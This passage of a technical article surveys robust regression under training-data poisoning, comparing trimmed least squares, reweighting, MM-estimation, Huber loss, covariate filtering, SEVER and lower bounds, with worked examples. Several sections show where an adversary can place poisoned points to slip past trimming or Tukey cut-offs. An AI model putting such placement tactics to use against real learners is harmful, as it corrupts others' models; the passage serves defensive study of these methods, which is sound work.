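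A learner can estimate the mean μ of a resilient set even after an adversary has added arbitrary points. Suppose a share ε of the N points is poisoned, with ε below one half. Suppose also that the (1 − ε)N true samples are resilient, meaning that if any share of them up to ε/(1 − ε) is deleted, the mean of the rest is within s of μ. The learner finds any set of (1 − ε)N points that is resilient to the same degree around some point, and reports that point. The chosen set may contain poisoned points, but it shares at least (1 − 2ε)N points with the true samples, because both sets contain (1 − ε)N of the same N points. This overlap is at least a share 1 − ε/(1 − ε) of either set. By resilience, the mean of the shared points is therefore within s of both μ and the learner's answer, so the answer is wrong by at most 2s.

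With ε = 10%, the true samples must withstand the loss of 11.1% of their number. For a large normal sample in one dimension, s is then 0.213σ and the error is at most 0.43σ. If only the variance is bounded, the error is at most 0.71σ. Steinhardt and colleagues also show that resilience is equivalent to having thin tails, meaning that in every direction the mean of the most extreme share η of the data is at most s(1 − η)/η from the centre.

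This result shows what is possible in principle, but searching all subsets takes exponential time, and the proof covers means rather than regression coefficients. A trimmed learner doesn't check for resilience, and it can keep poisoned points in place of true samples.

### How trimming turns adding into replacing

The deletion share ε/(1 − ε) in the proof equals p/n, so p added points correspond to p deleted true samples. A trimmed learner that knows p and keeps h = n of the n + p points actually discards one true sample for every poisoned point it keeps. If it keeps all p poisoned points, it fits them along with n − p true samples, which is the same data set an adversary would produce by replacing p true samples.

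A small corruption can make a trimmed learner discard true samples and keep the adversary's points. In the ten-point example from earlier sections, the true samples are y = x ± 0.5 at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Instead of two points at (2, −6), the adversary now adds two at (2, 1). They lie 1 below the true line, twice as far as a true sample, and well within the range of the true responses. The naive fit is y = −0.125 + 0.875x, and its largest residuals belong to two true samples, (2, 2.5) and (1, 1.5), both above the line. A trimmed learner with h = 10 that starts from this fit discards them, refits to y = −0.28 + 0.77x, and stops.

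A better search would not help, because this line is also the exact LTS solution. Its trimmed sum of squares is 1.92, compared with 2.5 for the true line with both poisoned points discarded. Least squares would give the same line if the adversary had replaced (2, 2.5) and (1, 1.5) with its two points. The line is further from y = x than the naive fit, because trimming discarded the two true samples that most offset the poisoned points.

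If the adversary adds p points exactly on the true line, they do no harm to least squares, but a learner that discards p points still loses p true samples. These samples come from both sides of the line, so losing them makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

An adversary that adds points has less freedom than one that can overwrite any sample, because it can displace only true samples with large residuals, and its own points must fit better than those. For the trimmed mean, Oliveira and colleagues prove that the damage is no worse than trimming the clean sample unevenly. If an adversary replaces m values and the learner trims k ≥ m from each end, the result lies between two trimmed means of the clean sample. One removes k − m values from the bottom and k + m from the top, and the other does the reverse. With 5% of a large normal sample replaced and 5% trimmed from each end,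 the worst case is losing 10% of the clean sample from one end, which shifts the mean by 0.195σ.

### Lost coverage

Some samples contribute far more than others to the precision of an estimated slope. Suppose 90 true samples lie at x = ±1 and ten at x = ±6, with each group split evenly between the two signs. The variance of the estimated slope is σ²/Σx², and Σx² is 90 + 360 = 450. The ten outer samples contribute 80% of that sum, so discarding them multiplies the variance by five, although they are only a tenth of the data. If an input varies only within one group of samples, discarding that group leaves the input's coefficient undetermined.

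If the relation is linear and the noise is the same everywhere, exact LTS has no particular tendency to discard true samples at distant inputs. The alternating algorithm may still discard them, because an error in the slope matters more there. A slope that is wrong by 0.3 shifts the residuals by 0.3 at x = 1 but by 1.8 at x = 6. The algorithm then discards the outer samples, which would have corrected the slope. LTS can also discard true samples when the relation bends at the edges, or when a rare group of cases follows a different rule from the majority.

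Zuo derives an influence function for LTS, which describes how much a tiny amount of contamination at a given point moves the fit. The influence is zero if the point's residual exceeds the cut-off. Below the cut-off, it grows with the residual and with the distance of the inputs, without limit. A distant true sample can therefore be among the most informative in the data or contribute nothing, depending on which side of the cut-off its residual falls on. A distant poisoned point with a residual just below the cut-off also pulls the fit strongly.

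Steinhardt and colleagues use a second version of resilience, which addresses coverage, to approximate data with fewer dimensions. It requires that no direction of variation dep
end on a small share of the points. For a single input centred at zero, no such share may hold more than three quarters of Σx². The example above fails this test for a share of 10%.

The efficiency table does not measure this loss. According to *Least Trimmed Squares Asymptotics* (Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen, 2023), the usual large-sample theory for LTS relies on assumptions that rule out leverage. The paper replaces this theory with a model that allows leverage but assumes the outliers' errors are extreme relative to those of the good points.

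### Regaining efficiency by reweighting

A learner can recover most of the lost precision with reweighted least squares, which uses the trimmed fit only as a starting point. The learner estimates the noise level σ̂ robustly, computes every point's residual from the trimmed fit, discards only the points with residuals larger than about 2.5σ̂ in absolute value, and fits the rest by least squares. On clean normal data, this discards only 1.2% of the points, whatever h the trimmed fit used.

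The moving-window calculation also gives the efficiency of this method. One round of reweighting passes on about 9% of the starting fit's error. It raises the efficiency of LTS from 7% to about 82% when LTS keeps half of the points, and from 28% to about 88% when LTS keeps three quarters. Repeating the step until the kept set no longer changes gives an efficiency of 90% in both cases.

Even 9% of the starting error can matter. Čížek points out that the reweighted fit converges no faster than the fit it starts from. The error of least median of squares, an older method that minimises the median squared residual, shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size. When reweighting starts from that method, the part of its error that remains makes up most of the reweighted fit's error in a large enough sample.

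In 2002, Gervini and Yohai proposed using the data to choose the cut-off. Their method compares the distribution of the residuals beyond 2.5σ̂ with a normal distribution, and discards only as many points as exceed the number normal noise would produce. If 10% of the points are gross outliers, it discards about 10%. If the data are clean and normal, the share discarded falls to zero as the sample grows, and the efficiency approaches 100%. The method keeps the breakdown point of the starting fit.

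Čížek's method, reweighted LTS, uses the same comparison to choose h and then runs LTS again with that h. In large samples, the result does not depend on the starting fit, even when the noise is skewed or its spread varies with the inputs.

### MM-estimation

MM-estimation, which Victor Yohai introduced in 1987, reduces the weight of a point gradually instead of discarding it at a cut-off. The learner proceeds in three steps:

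1. Find a fit with a high breakdown point, usually an S-estimate, which minimises a robust measure of the size of the residuals.
2. Take the noise level σ̂ from that fit and hold it fixed.
3. Starting from that fit, minimise the sum of a bounded loss of the residuals divided by σ̂.

Tukey's loss, a common choice, gives a point with standardised residual r the weight (1 − r²/c²)² when |r| is below c, and zero otherwise. With c = 4.685, the weight is 0.91 at r = 1 and 0.51 at r = 2.5. This c gives 95% efficiency on normally distributed data, whereas Čížek puts the efficiency of an S-estimate with the highest breakdown point at 28%. *Highly Efficient Estimators with High Breakdown Point for Linear Models* (2022) extends the approach to correlated observations, such as repeated measurements of the same people.

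### What the extra efficiency costs in bias

Both remedies gain precision by keeping points with moderately large residuals, and an adversary can put its points there. Suppose 10% of the values in a large normal sample are poisoned and all lie at 2.4σ. Even if the learner starts from the true mean and knows σ, reweighting with a cut-off of 2.5σ keeps all the poisoned points and moves the estimate by 0.24σ. The adaptive cut-off does no better, because there is no excess of points beyond 2.5σ, so it discards nothing and becomes least squares. Tukey's loss with c = 4.685 gives an error of about 0.20σ. LTS that keeps exactly 90% of the points has to discard most of the poisoned ones, and its error is only 0.05σ, although an adversary that expected LTS would place its points closer to the mean.

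In regression, the adversary can also use leverage. Suppose the inputs and the noise are both normal with standard deviation 1, the sample is unlimited, and a fraction ε = 0.1 of the points are poisoned. The adversary puts its points at extreme inputs, exactly on a line whose slope is wrong by t. Each poisoned point then has the maximum loss on the true line, which we set to 1, and no loss on the wrong line. But on the wrong line, the residuals of the true samples have variance 1 + t² instead of 1. The wrong line has the lower total loss if this raises the average loss of the true samples by less than ε/(1 − ε), or about 0.11.

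A wide cut-off makes that condition easier to meet because ordinary residuals then have only a small fraction of the maximum loss. The next table shows the largest t for which the learner chooses the wrong line, assuming it finds the line with the lowest total loss and, for Tukey's loss, is given the noise level.

| Method | Efficiency on clean data | Largest error in the slope |
|---|---|---|
| LTS, 90% kept | 56% | 0.94 |
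| Tukey's loss, c = 1.548 | 28% | 0.91 |
| Tukey's loss, c = 4.685 | 95% | 1.13 |

The second row uses the cut-off that gives an S-estimate its 50% breakdown point. Moving to the third row more than triples the efficiency and increases the worst error by about a quarter. Real MM-estimates have to estimate the noise level and start from the S-estimate, which complicates the calculation. *On the maximum bias functions of MM-estimates and constrained M-estimates of regression* (2007) derives an upper bound on the error in that case from an equation with the same term ε/(1 − ε).

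Estimating the noise level usually widens the cut-off further. Klooster and Nielsen show that two standard robust measures of spread, the interquartile range and the median absolute deviation, do not converge to the true noise level under contamination and typically overestimate it. If 10% of the values are far out, split evenly between the two sides, the median absolute deviation is 13% too high. A cut-off intended to be 2.5σ is then 2.8σ, so the adversary can place points farther out without having them discarded.

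## Which other robust methods exist, and what can any method guarantee?

Trimming and Tukey's loss both cap how much a single point can add to the objective, but this can give the objective several local minima. With a convex loss, every local minimum is global. The two standard convex alternatives to squared error grow more slowly than it does, but they have no cap.

### Huber loss and least absolute deviations

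Least absolute deviations minimises the sum of |rᵢ|, where rᵢ is the residual of point i. Huber's loss is r²/2 when |r| is at most a threshold c, and c|r| − c²/2 otherwise, so it treats small residuals like least squares and large ones like absolute deviations. Standard solvers minimise either objective quickly.

At the least squares minimum, the sum of rᵢxᵢ over all points is zero, where rᵢ is the residual of point i and xᵢ is its input vector. Least absolute deviations replaces rᵢ in this sum with its sign, and Huber regression clips rᵢ to the range from −c to c. With c = 1, Huber regression clips residuals of −8 and −8,000 to −1, so both have the same effect on the fit for a given xᵢ.

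This helps a great deal when the poisoned points have ordinary inputs. In the ten-point example with two points added at (2, −6), the true line predicts 2 at x = 2, but least squares predicts −1. Least absolute deviations has many equally good fits on these twelve points, and all predict between 1.17 and 1.5 there.

Huber regression also amounts to estimating the corruption of each point. Suppose the learner subtracts a correction zᵢ from each residual rᵢ and minimises the sum of (rᵢ − zᵢ)²/2 + c|zᵢ|, where the second term penalises large corrections. With the best choice of zᵢ, each point contributes Huber's loss to the sum. If |rᵢ| is at most c, the best correction is zero and the point contributes rᵢ²/2. Otherwise the best correction reduces the residual's absolute value to c, and the point contributes c|rᵢ| − c²/2.

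Neither method limits the inputs, which multiply the clipped residuals. Under least absolute deviations, the ten true samples can pull on the slope with a total strength of at most 12, the sum of their absolute inputs. A single poisoned point at x = 20 pulls with a strength of 20 unless the line passes through it. The pulls can therefore balance only if the line passes exactly through the poisoned point, whatever its response. With the point at (20, −6), the fit is y = −0.5 − 0.275x, whose slope is slightly worse than the −0.23 from least squares. By the same argument, the Huber regression line must pass within c of the poisoned point.

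With more true samples, the adversary only has to place its points further out. If the inputs are clean, however, a point can have extreme leverage only if the true process produces it. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* cites a proof that, with clean inputs, Huber regression has an error of order σ(√(d/N) + ε), up to a logarithmic factor in the number of coefficients d, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The contamination part of this error, σε, does not grow with d.

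### Filtering the inputs first

A far-out point can do this damage only if the learner includes it in the fit. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, therefore examine the inputs before using the responses. They quote Huber's own doubts about regression methods with a high breakdown point: he thought that a statistician who finds a sizeable minority group in the data should disentangle it from the rest, not suppress it. Their method has three steps:

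1. Rescale the inputs so that clean inputs would have variance 1 in every direction.
2. Look for a direction in which the inputs vary much more than that. Remove points that lie far out in that direction, and repeat until no such direction remains.
3. Fit the remaining points by Huber regression, least absolute deviations or least trimmed squares (LTS).

Step 2 works because a group of points cannot have extreme inputs without inflating the variance. If 5% of the points sit at a distance of 10 in one direction, they add about 5 to a variance that should be 1. After filtering, any remaining poisoned group is either very small or not very far out. Pensia and colleagues show that the classical methods succeed when the inputs are spread nearly equally in all directions. The filter does not use the responses, so it leaves points such as (2, −6) in place, and the robust fit has to limit their effect.

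The theory requires clean inputs with mean zero, a known covariance and bounded fourth moments, and noise that is independent of the inputs. The error that contamination causes then depends on the fit in step 3:

- Huber regression has an error of order σε√log(1/ε) when the inputs are normal. When the inputs have only k bounded moments, with k at least 4, the order is σε^(1−1/k).
- LTS has an error of order σε^(1/2−1/k) when the noise has k bounded moments. With four moments this is only ε^(1/4).
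- Least absolute deviations has an error of the order of the average absolute noise, and this bound does not shrink as ε falls.

With a correction step, LTS and least absolute deviations can match the methods that otherwise outperform them. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the average of x times the residual equals the true coefficients minus the fitted ones, so a robust estimate of that average gives the correction to add to the fit. Least absolute deviations also needs no tuning, whereas Huber regression needs a threshold and LTS needs a choice of h.

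All of this can be computed in polynomial time. The demanding assumption is that the covariance is known, because the learner needs to know the inputs' usual spread in each direction to detect an abnormal one. If the covariance is unknown but each direction's variance is within a factor of two of 1, the guarantee for filtered Huber regression weakens to σ√ε. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, this is 0.1σ, compared with 0.02σ for normal inputs with known covariance.

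### Scoring points by their gradients

Filtering looks at the inputs alone, and trimming looks at residuals alone. SEVER, from Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, uses the gradient of each point's loss, which for squared error is the residual times the inputs (with a minus sign). A point moves a fit through its gradient, so the poisoned points can do serious damage only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction. SEVER searches for that direction:

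1. Fit the model to all remaining points with any ordinary learner.
2. Compute the gradient of each point's loss at that fit, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction v in which these gradients vary most (the top singular vector of the matrix of gradients).
4. Score each point by the square of its gradient's component along v.
5. If the scores sum to less than a set limit, stop. Otherwise draw a threshold at random between zero and the highest score, remove every point that reaches it, and return to step 1.

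The twelve points with two at (2, −6) show how this differs from ranking residuals. At the naive fit, y = −1, each poisoned point has a residual of −5 and a score of 125. The true sample at (2, 2.5) has a residual of 3.5 and a score of 61, and the one at (2, 1.5) has a score of 31. The true sample at (−2, −2.5) scores only 4, and none of the samples at x = 0 or x = −1 scores above 0.5. The threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 125, so this round always removes both poisoned points. It has a 49% chance of removing (2, 2.5), and it removes 0.9 true samples on average.

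The random threshold makes a point's chance of removal proportional to its score. So a round removes more poisoned points than true samples on average whenever the poisoned points account for more than half of the total score. Here they account for 250 of the total score of 363.

SEVER's guarantee assumes that, at every set of coefficients the learner might consider, the gradients of the true samples have variance at most s² in every direction. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then finds coefficients at which the gradient of the true expected loss is at most of order s√ε, apart from the base learner's inaccuracy. This bound does not grow with the number of coefficients. If the loss has curvature of at least ξ in every direction, as squared error does when the inputs vary in every direction, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most order εs²/ξ, and the distance to the best coefficients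 is of order √ε.

In regression, s depends on the size of the region the learner searches as well as on the noise level, because the gradients of true samples spread out as the coefficients move away from the truth. Pensia and colleagues describe the resulting rates as suboptimal for linear regression. SEVER's advantages are that it also applies to classifiers and neural networks, and that it adds little computation, since it needs only one singular vector per round beyond the base learner.

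### Regression with trimmed means

Oliveira and Resende (2023), in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, use a trimmed mean to compare candidate models in pairs. For models f and g, their estimator subtracts the loss of g from the loss of f at every point and takes the trimmed mean of these differences. The score of f is the largest trimmed mean over all choices of g, and the estimator selects the model with the lowest score.

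In the twelve-point example, let f be the true line y = x and g the naive fit y = −1. The loss of f minus the loss of g is 39 at each poisoned point and between −12 and 0 at the true samples. The average over all twelve points is 4, so choosing by the ordinary average selects y = −1. Dropping the two largest and two smallest differences removes both poisoned points and leaves an average of −1.5, which selects y = x.

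Because the learner trims differences at both ends, an adversary gains nothing by making a point's loss very large under both models. The method needs no bound on the inputs or responses, but it does require that the difference between any candidate and the best model is not concentrated on a few rare inputs, and that the noise multiplied by this difference has k bounded moments. The contamination error is then of order ε^(1−1/k). Oliveira and Resende show that this is the best possible dependence on ε in the related problem of estimating means. Median-of-means methods, which split the sample into blocks, average each block and take a median of the results, cannot in general do better than order √ε, however many moments are bounded.

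The method is hard to compute because the learner has to search over all rival models for each candidate, and the trimmed set changes with every pair. You and Liu (2026), in *Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, call this computation highly challenging even for linear regression. Oliveira and Resende's own experiments use a heuristic instead.

### TRIM's guarantee for the exact minimum

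Jagielski and colleagues prove a guarantee of a different kind for TRIM, their trimmed regression method. It involves no ε-rate and makes no assumptions about the distribution of the inputs, the noise or the poison. Let α = p/n be below 1, and let L* be the loss that the learner would reach by training on the n true samples alone, including any penalty. Let θ̂ be the model that exactly minimises the trimmed loss with h = n. Theorem 2 of their paper then states that some set of (1 − α)n true samples has

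mean squared error of θ̂ ≤ L*/(1 − α)

The proof takes three steps. First, the learner could have kept the n true samples, which can be fitted with a loss of L*, so the lowest trimmed loss is at most L*. The squared residuals of the kept points therefore sum to at most nL*, since any penalty only adds to the loss. Second, at most p = αn of the n kept points are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are true samples. Third, because these true samples are among the kept points, their squared residuals also sum to at most nL*, and dividing by (1 − α)n gives the bound.

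The factor is 1.25 when α = 20% and 2 when α = 50%. In terms of the contamination fraction ε, it is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.33 when ε = 20%.

Jagielski and colleagues interpret the result as bounding the poisoned model's error at about 1.25 times the clean model's, for α up to 20%. They argue that a large subset of the true samples should have nearly the same error as the whole set. But the learner chose this subset by leaving out the true samples that its own model fits worst.

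The earlier example with two poisoned points at (2, 1) shows the difference. Its exact solution is y = −0.28 + 0.77x, with α at 20%. On the eight true samples that the learner keeps, the mean squared error is 0.22, within the bound of 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.31. The error is 1.26 on the two true samples it discards and 0.43 over all ten, or 1.72 times the clean loss.

The error on the omitted αn samples can be unlimited. Suppose 80 true samples lie at x = 0 and 20 at x = 10, and the adversary adds 20 points at x = 10 that follow a different line with the same scatter. A trimmed learner can fit either group at x = 10 equally well, so it may well keep the wrong one. Theorem 2 still holds because the model fits the 80 samples at x = 0, but the prediction at x = 10 can be wrong by any amount.

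Liu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, found a similar threshold for the inputs. Their learner first has to identify the low-dimensional subspace that contains the true inputs. They prove that no algorithm can do this reliably once the poisoned points are as numerous as the true samples outside some smaller subspace. Their method then trims within the recovered subspace, and its error bound, a forerunner of Theorem 2, is proportional to

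σ²(1 + √(1/(1 − α)))²

This bounds the error on new inputs, not just on a chosen subset of the training points. But the bound falls only to 4σ² as α falls to zero, so it is far from tight when there is little poison.

The guarantee does not cover local minima. When two points at (2, −6) trap the alternating algorithm at y = −1.6 − 0.6x, the mean squared error on the eight true samples it keeps is 4.1, 13 times the bound.

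Under stronger assumptions, local solutions are good enough. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Das and colleagues, 2022) analyses an alternating algorithm that first discards the points with the largest responses in absolute value. The analysis assumes thin-tailed inputs, normal noise, corruption of the responses only, a small enough ε and at least on the order of d/ε² samples. The algorithm's final coefficients are then within order σε log(1/ε) of the truth, whereas earlier analyses of iterative trimming had given an error of order σ.

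At the stopping point, the pulls of the kept points on the fit balance. If the fit is wrong by a vector e, the true samples in the kept set pull it back with a force that grows with the length of e, and the poisoned points in the kept set must pull equally hard in the opposite direction. The poisoned points are few, and their residuals cannot exceed those of the discarded points, so they can balance the true samples only if e is short. This argument does not apply to the twelve-point example, which is too small and has too large a share of poison.

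When inputs are corrupted, Awasthi and colleagues first apply the filter of Pensia and colleagues. This achieves the same rate, again only if the learner knows the covariance. Awasthi and colleagues also cover models for counts and proportions, with errors close to order ε.

### The error that no method can avoid

Diakonikolas and Kane's argument that two different truths can produce the same data gives exact numbers for normal distributions.

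Take two normal densities f₁ and f₂ with standard deviation σ and means δσ apart. If the truth is f₁, the adversary adds points only where f₂ is higher than f₁, in proportion to the difference. If the truth is f₂, it does the reverse. When the area between the curves on either side equals ε/(1 − ε), both mixtures come out as

(1 − ε) × the larger of f₁ and f₂

The learner's data have the same distribution in both cases, so no sample size will separate them. The area is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ is the normal distribution function. For ε = 0.1 the area must equal 0.111, which gives δ = 0.28. Any estimate is therefore at least 0.14σ away from one of the two means, and the midpoint is the best choice.

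This adversary is the one in Huber's model, so the bound also holds against stronger ones.

A regression slope allows the same construction. Let a single input be normal with standard deviation 1, and let two lines through the origin have slopes δσ apart. The area between the joint distributions of inputs and responses is (2/π)·arctan(δ/2). Setting it equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives a forced error of

σ · tan(πε/(2(1 − ε)))

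At ε = 0.1 this is 0.18σ. In the previous section, under the same conditions and with σ = 1, an adversary could cause an error of 0.94 in exact LTS and 1.13 in regression with a common version of Tukey's loss. Those errors came from poisoned points at extreme inputs, which covariate filtering removes.

For small ε, the forced error is proportional to ε. The normal density at its centre is about 0.4/σ, so shifting the curve by a small amount δσ leaves an area of about 0.4δ under the new curve but not the old one. The adversary can cover an area of about ε, which allows a shift of 2.5εσ and forces an error of half that, 1.25εσ. Any noise with a smooth density of known shape gives an error of the same order.

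### Heavy tails

If the learner knows only that the noise has variance at most σ², and not its shape, the adversary can force a much larger error. Suppose the learner sees 80% of the values at 0, 10% at 3.18σ and 10% at −3.18σ, and knows that ε is 0.1. The positive values may be true and the negative ones poisoned, or the other way round. Both explanations are consistent with the variance limit. The true mean is 0.35σ in one case and −0.35σ in the other, so the adversary can force an error of 0.35σ.

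In general, this construction forces an error of σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)), which is of order √ε. Like deletion bias, this error comes from rare large values, which the learner cannot distinguish from poisoned points. The next table compares the forced errors.

| ε | Mean, normal data | Slope, normal inputs and noise | Mean, bounded variance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013σ | 0.016σ | 0.10σ |
| 5% | 0.066σ | 0.083σ | 0.24σ |
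| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.18σ | 0.35σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 0.41σ | 0.58σ |

Reducing the contamination from 10% to 1% cuts the error an adversary can force by a factor of 11 if the data are known to be normal, but by a factor of only 3.5 if nothing is known beyond the variance.

Bounds on higher moments fall in between. If the k-th moment is bounded, a share ε of the samples can lie no further out than about ε^(−1/k), so they contribute at most order ε^(1−1/k) to the mean. This is √ε for k = 2 and ε^(3/4) for k = 4, and it approaches ε as k grows. Oliveira and Resende's estimator reaches the ε^(1−1/k) rate.

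In regression, the tails of the inputs matter as well as those of the noise. Pensia and colleagues assume that the noise is independent of the inputs, so the rate for filtered Huber regression depends only on the moments of the inputs. Noise that has the same distribution at every input cannot be mistaken for a slope, even if it has heavy tails.

### Optimal rates and computing time

For normal inputs with a known covariance and normal noise, the best possible error is of order σ(√(d/N) + ε). The estimator known to reach it maximises the regression depth. This depth is the smallest number of points whose removal would let some change in the coefficients improve the fit at every remaining point. Nobody can compute this estimator when there are many coefficients, but efficient methods come close, as the next table shows. The table gives only the error from contamination, and its second-to-last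 column ignores constants.

| Method | Main assumptions | Order of the error | At ε = 1% | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum regression depth | Normal inputs and noise | σε | 0.01σ | No |
| Huber regression alone | Clean, normal inputs | σε | 0.01σ | Yes |
| Filtering, then Huber regression | Normal inputs, known covariance | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.02σ | Yes |
| Filtering, then iterative trimming | Thin-tailed inputs, known covariance, normal noise | σε log(1/ε) | 0.05σ | Yes |
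| SEVER | Gradient variance at most s² | s√ε | 0.1s | Yes |
| Trimmed-mean regression | Four bounded moments | σε^(3/4) | 0.03σ | No |

The SEVER row refers to the gradient, and the others to the coefficients or predictions.

When the learner does not know the covariance of the inputs, the number of samples becomes the main constraint. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) lists efficient algorithms from 2019 and 2025 that reach an error of order σε log(1/ε) with about d²/ε² samples. With that many samples, a learner can estimate the covariance robustly, rescale the inputs, and proceed as if the covariance were known.

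Faster algorithms that use only about d samples skip this step, and their error depends on the condition number κ, which is the variance of the inputs in the direction where they vary most divided by the variance in the direction where they vary least. κ can be large even after the learner standardises each input. For example, two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.98 have κ = 99.

These algorithms typically run gradient descent using a robust estimate of the average gradient. When the current coefficients are wrong by a vector e, the estimate has an error of about √ε times the length of e. The true gradient is smaller in directions where the inputs hardly vary, and can be κ times smaller than e. If κ is too large, the error exceeds the gradient and the descent can move in the wrong direction.

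Adil and colleagues give an algorithm with error of order σ√(εκ) that uses about d/ε⁴ samples, provided εκ is below some constant. The best earlier algorithm with the same error and condition needed a number of samples that grew with d². Ignoring constants, the condition limits ε to about 1% when κ = 99. The more accurate methods need d²/ε² samples, so the new algorithm needs fewer only if d exceeds about 1/ε², which is 100 at 10% contamination and 10,000 at 1%.

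They also give evidence that these limits apply to efficient algorithms in general, not only to current ones. Statistical query algorithms are a broad class that use the data only through approximate averages. To improve on σ√(εκ), they need either exponentially many queries or queries so precise that answering them takes on the order of d² samples. A second result, for tests based on low-degree polynomials, suggests that when εκ is large, an efficient learner needs roughly the smaller of dε²κ² and ε²d² samples to do much better than always predicting zero. Neither result rules out every polynomial-time algorithm.

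### Clean inputs

*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* found an exception to the σε limit. In its model, the inputs are clean and normal, and at every input the response is corrupted with the same probability ε. The best possible contamination error is then of order

σε/√log(Nε²/d)

This falls to zero as the sample grows, even though the share of poisoned points stays the same. The result also refutes an earlier paper's claim that clean inputs do not improve the σε rate.

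With one input variable, the estimator fits least absolute deviations to only the points whose input is at least t in absolute value. A corrupted response moves the fitted value at a distant input about as much as it would elsewhere, but the slope is the fitted value divided by the distance, so the slope's error falls in proportion to 1/t. The estimator therefore keeps the points with the highest leverage, which covariate filtering would discard. This works because the adversary cannot change the inputs.

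The gain grows slowly with the number of samples. With ε = 0.1, one input and a million samples, the logarithm is 9.2, so the improvement is about a factor of three. With many inputs, the estimator has to search over all directions, and the paper proves that any statistical query algorithm with error below σε needs exponentially many queries or exponentially fine precision. The gain also disappears if the adversary can choose which responses to corrupt, because the adversary can then concentrate on the samples with the most informative inputs.

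### Nonlinear models and dynamical systems

Work by You and Liu extends the theory of trimming to nonlinear regression, including polynomial, exponential and power curves. Their estimator averages the losses between two quantiles, so it can drop the smallest losses as well as the largest. LTS is the special case that uses squared losses and drops only the largest. They prove that the estimator is stable under small changes to the data distribution if and only if it drops some of the largest losses, whether or not it also drops the smallest.

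They also bound the error when an adversary corrupts both inputs and responses, without filtering the inputs. For linear regression, their bound depends on ε and the sample size in the same way as that of Pensia and colleagues, but grows faster with the number of inputs. The correction step described earlier removes this disadvantage. The proof shows that, with high probability, the trimmed loss is lower at the true parameters than at any parameters outside a certain neighbourhood, so the guarantee covers only the global minimum.

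In a time series, each observation is the response in one training pair and the input in the next, so contamination cannot be limited to the responses. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, study a linear dynamical system, in which the state at each time is a matrix A times the previous state, plus noise. One corrupted observation corrupts two consecutive training pairs, so corrupting 10% of the observations can corrupt 20% of the pairs.

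Their version of trimmed least squares keeps a pair only if it keeps both observations. Choosing observations is therefore harder than ranking residuals, because dropping one observation changes the value of keeping its neighbours. They propose several relaxations that can keep part of an observation, and alternate between solving a relaxation and refitting A. The relaxed versions have no error guarantee.

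The guarantee they do prove is for an estimator that works like the penalised form of Huber regression. It gives each pair a correction vector, with a penalty on the vector's length, after removing pairs with very large observations. If A has m non-zero entries, the state has d dimensions and the series has T observations, the joint error in A and the corrections is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

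√(m/T) + √(dε)

The term √(dε) grows with the dimension and is much larger than the order-ε term for ordinary regression. With ten dimensions and 1% contamination, it is 0.32. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi believe the bound is close to optimal for estimating A and the corruptions together, but not for estimating A alone. The bound also assumes that the system's states do not grow over time and that the adversary chooses which times to corrupt without seeing the data, though it can choose the corrupted values freely.

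## When does trimming beat least squares?

Trimming makes estimates less precise on clean data, but when an adversary adds training points, it can remove an error that more data would not reduce. For the mean of a sample, a short calculation shows which effect is larger.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the learner estimates a mean from N values, and the true samples are normal with standard deviation σ. A share ε of the values is poisoned, and all the poisoned values lie kσ above the true mean. They move the ordinary average, which is the least-squares estimate, by εkσ. The variance of the average is about σ²/N, so its mean squared error is about

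σ²(ε²k² + 1/N)

Now suppose a trimmed learner discards 10% of the values, and that this removes the bias. At an efficiency of 56%, its variance is 1.78 times that of least squares, so its mean squared error is 1.78σ²/N. It does better than least squares when

εk > √(0.78/N)

If trimming discards a different share, 0.78 becomes 1/efficiency − 1. The next table gives the value that εk must exceed.

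| Share discarded | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 0.051 | 0.016 |

With five poisoned values among 100, discarding 10% of the values beats least squares only if the poisoned ones lie more than 1.8σ from the center. Reweighting after the trimmed fit lowers the threshold above which trimming beats least squares. For a learner that first keeps 75% of 100 values, the threshold falls from 0.16 to 0.04 and efficiency rises to about 88%.

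If the adversary controls a fixed share of the data, larger samples favour trimming, because the variance shrinks as N grows and the bias does not. If the adversary instead controls a fixed number of points p, the condition becomes pk > √(0.78N), and larger samples favour least squares. A single poisoned value must then lie 9σ out among 100 values, or 28σ out among 1,000, before discarding 10% beats least squares.

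The calculation ignores the trimmed estimate's own bias, which is reasonable only if the poison lies well beyond the cut-off. A learner that discards 10% of a normal sample has its cut-off at 1.64σ. A small amount of poison inside the cut-off stays in the fit and moves the estimate by 1.78εkσ. This is further than it moves the ordinary average, because the window of kept points moves with the estimate. For 50 poisoned values among 1,000, the calculation gives a break-even distance of 0.6σ, but trimming makes the error worse at that distance. In large samples, whether trimming helps depends on whether the poison lies beyond the cut-off.

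In a regression with d coefficients, the variance of the least-squares predictions, averaged over the training inputs, is dσ²/N. Discarding 10% of the points therefore beats least squares only if the poison shifts the predictions by a root-mean-square amount of more than σ√(0.78d/N). With 840 points, this threshold is 0.11σ for 13 coefficients and 0.51σ for 275.

### The early experiments

Experiments from 2017 to 2020 strongly favoured trimming. Those results are now outdated, since *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports tests in which most defences did more damage than using no defence.

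One of the earliest examples is *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (2017), by Liu, Li and colleagues, who trained a model to recognise malicious internet domains from 18,000 records. The accuracy of ridge regression fell sharply once the poison reached about 22% of the size of the data set, while the accuracy of their trimmed method stayed almost perfect until about 55%.

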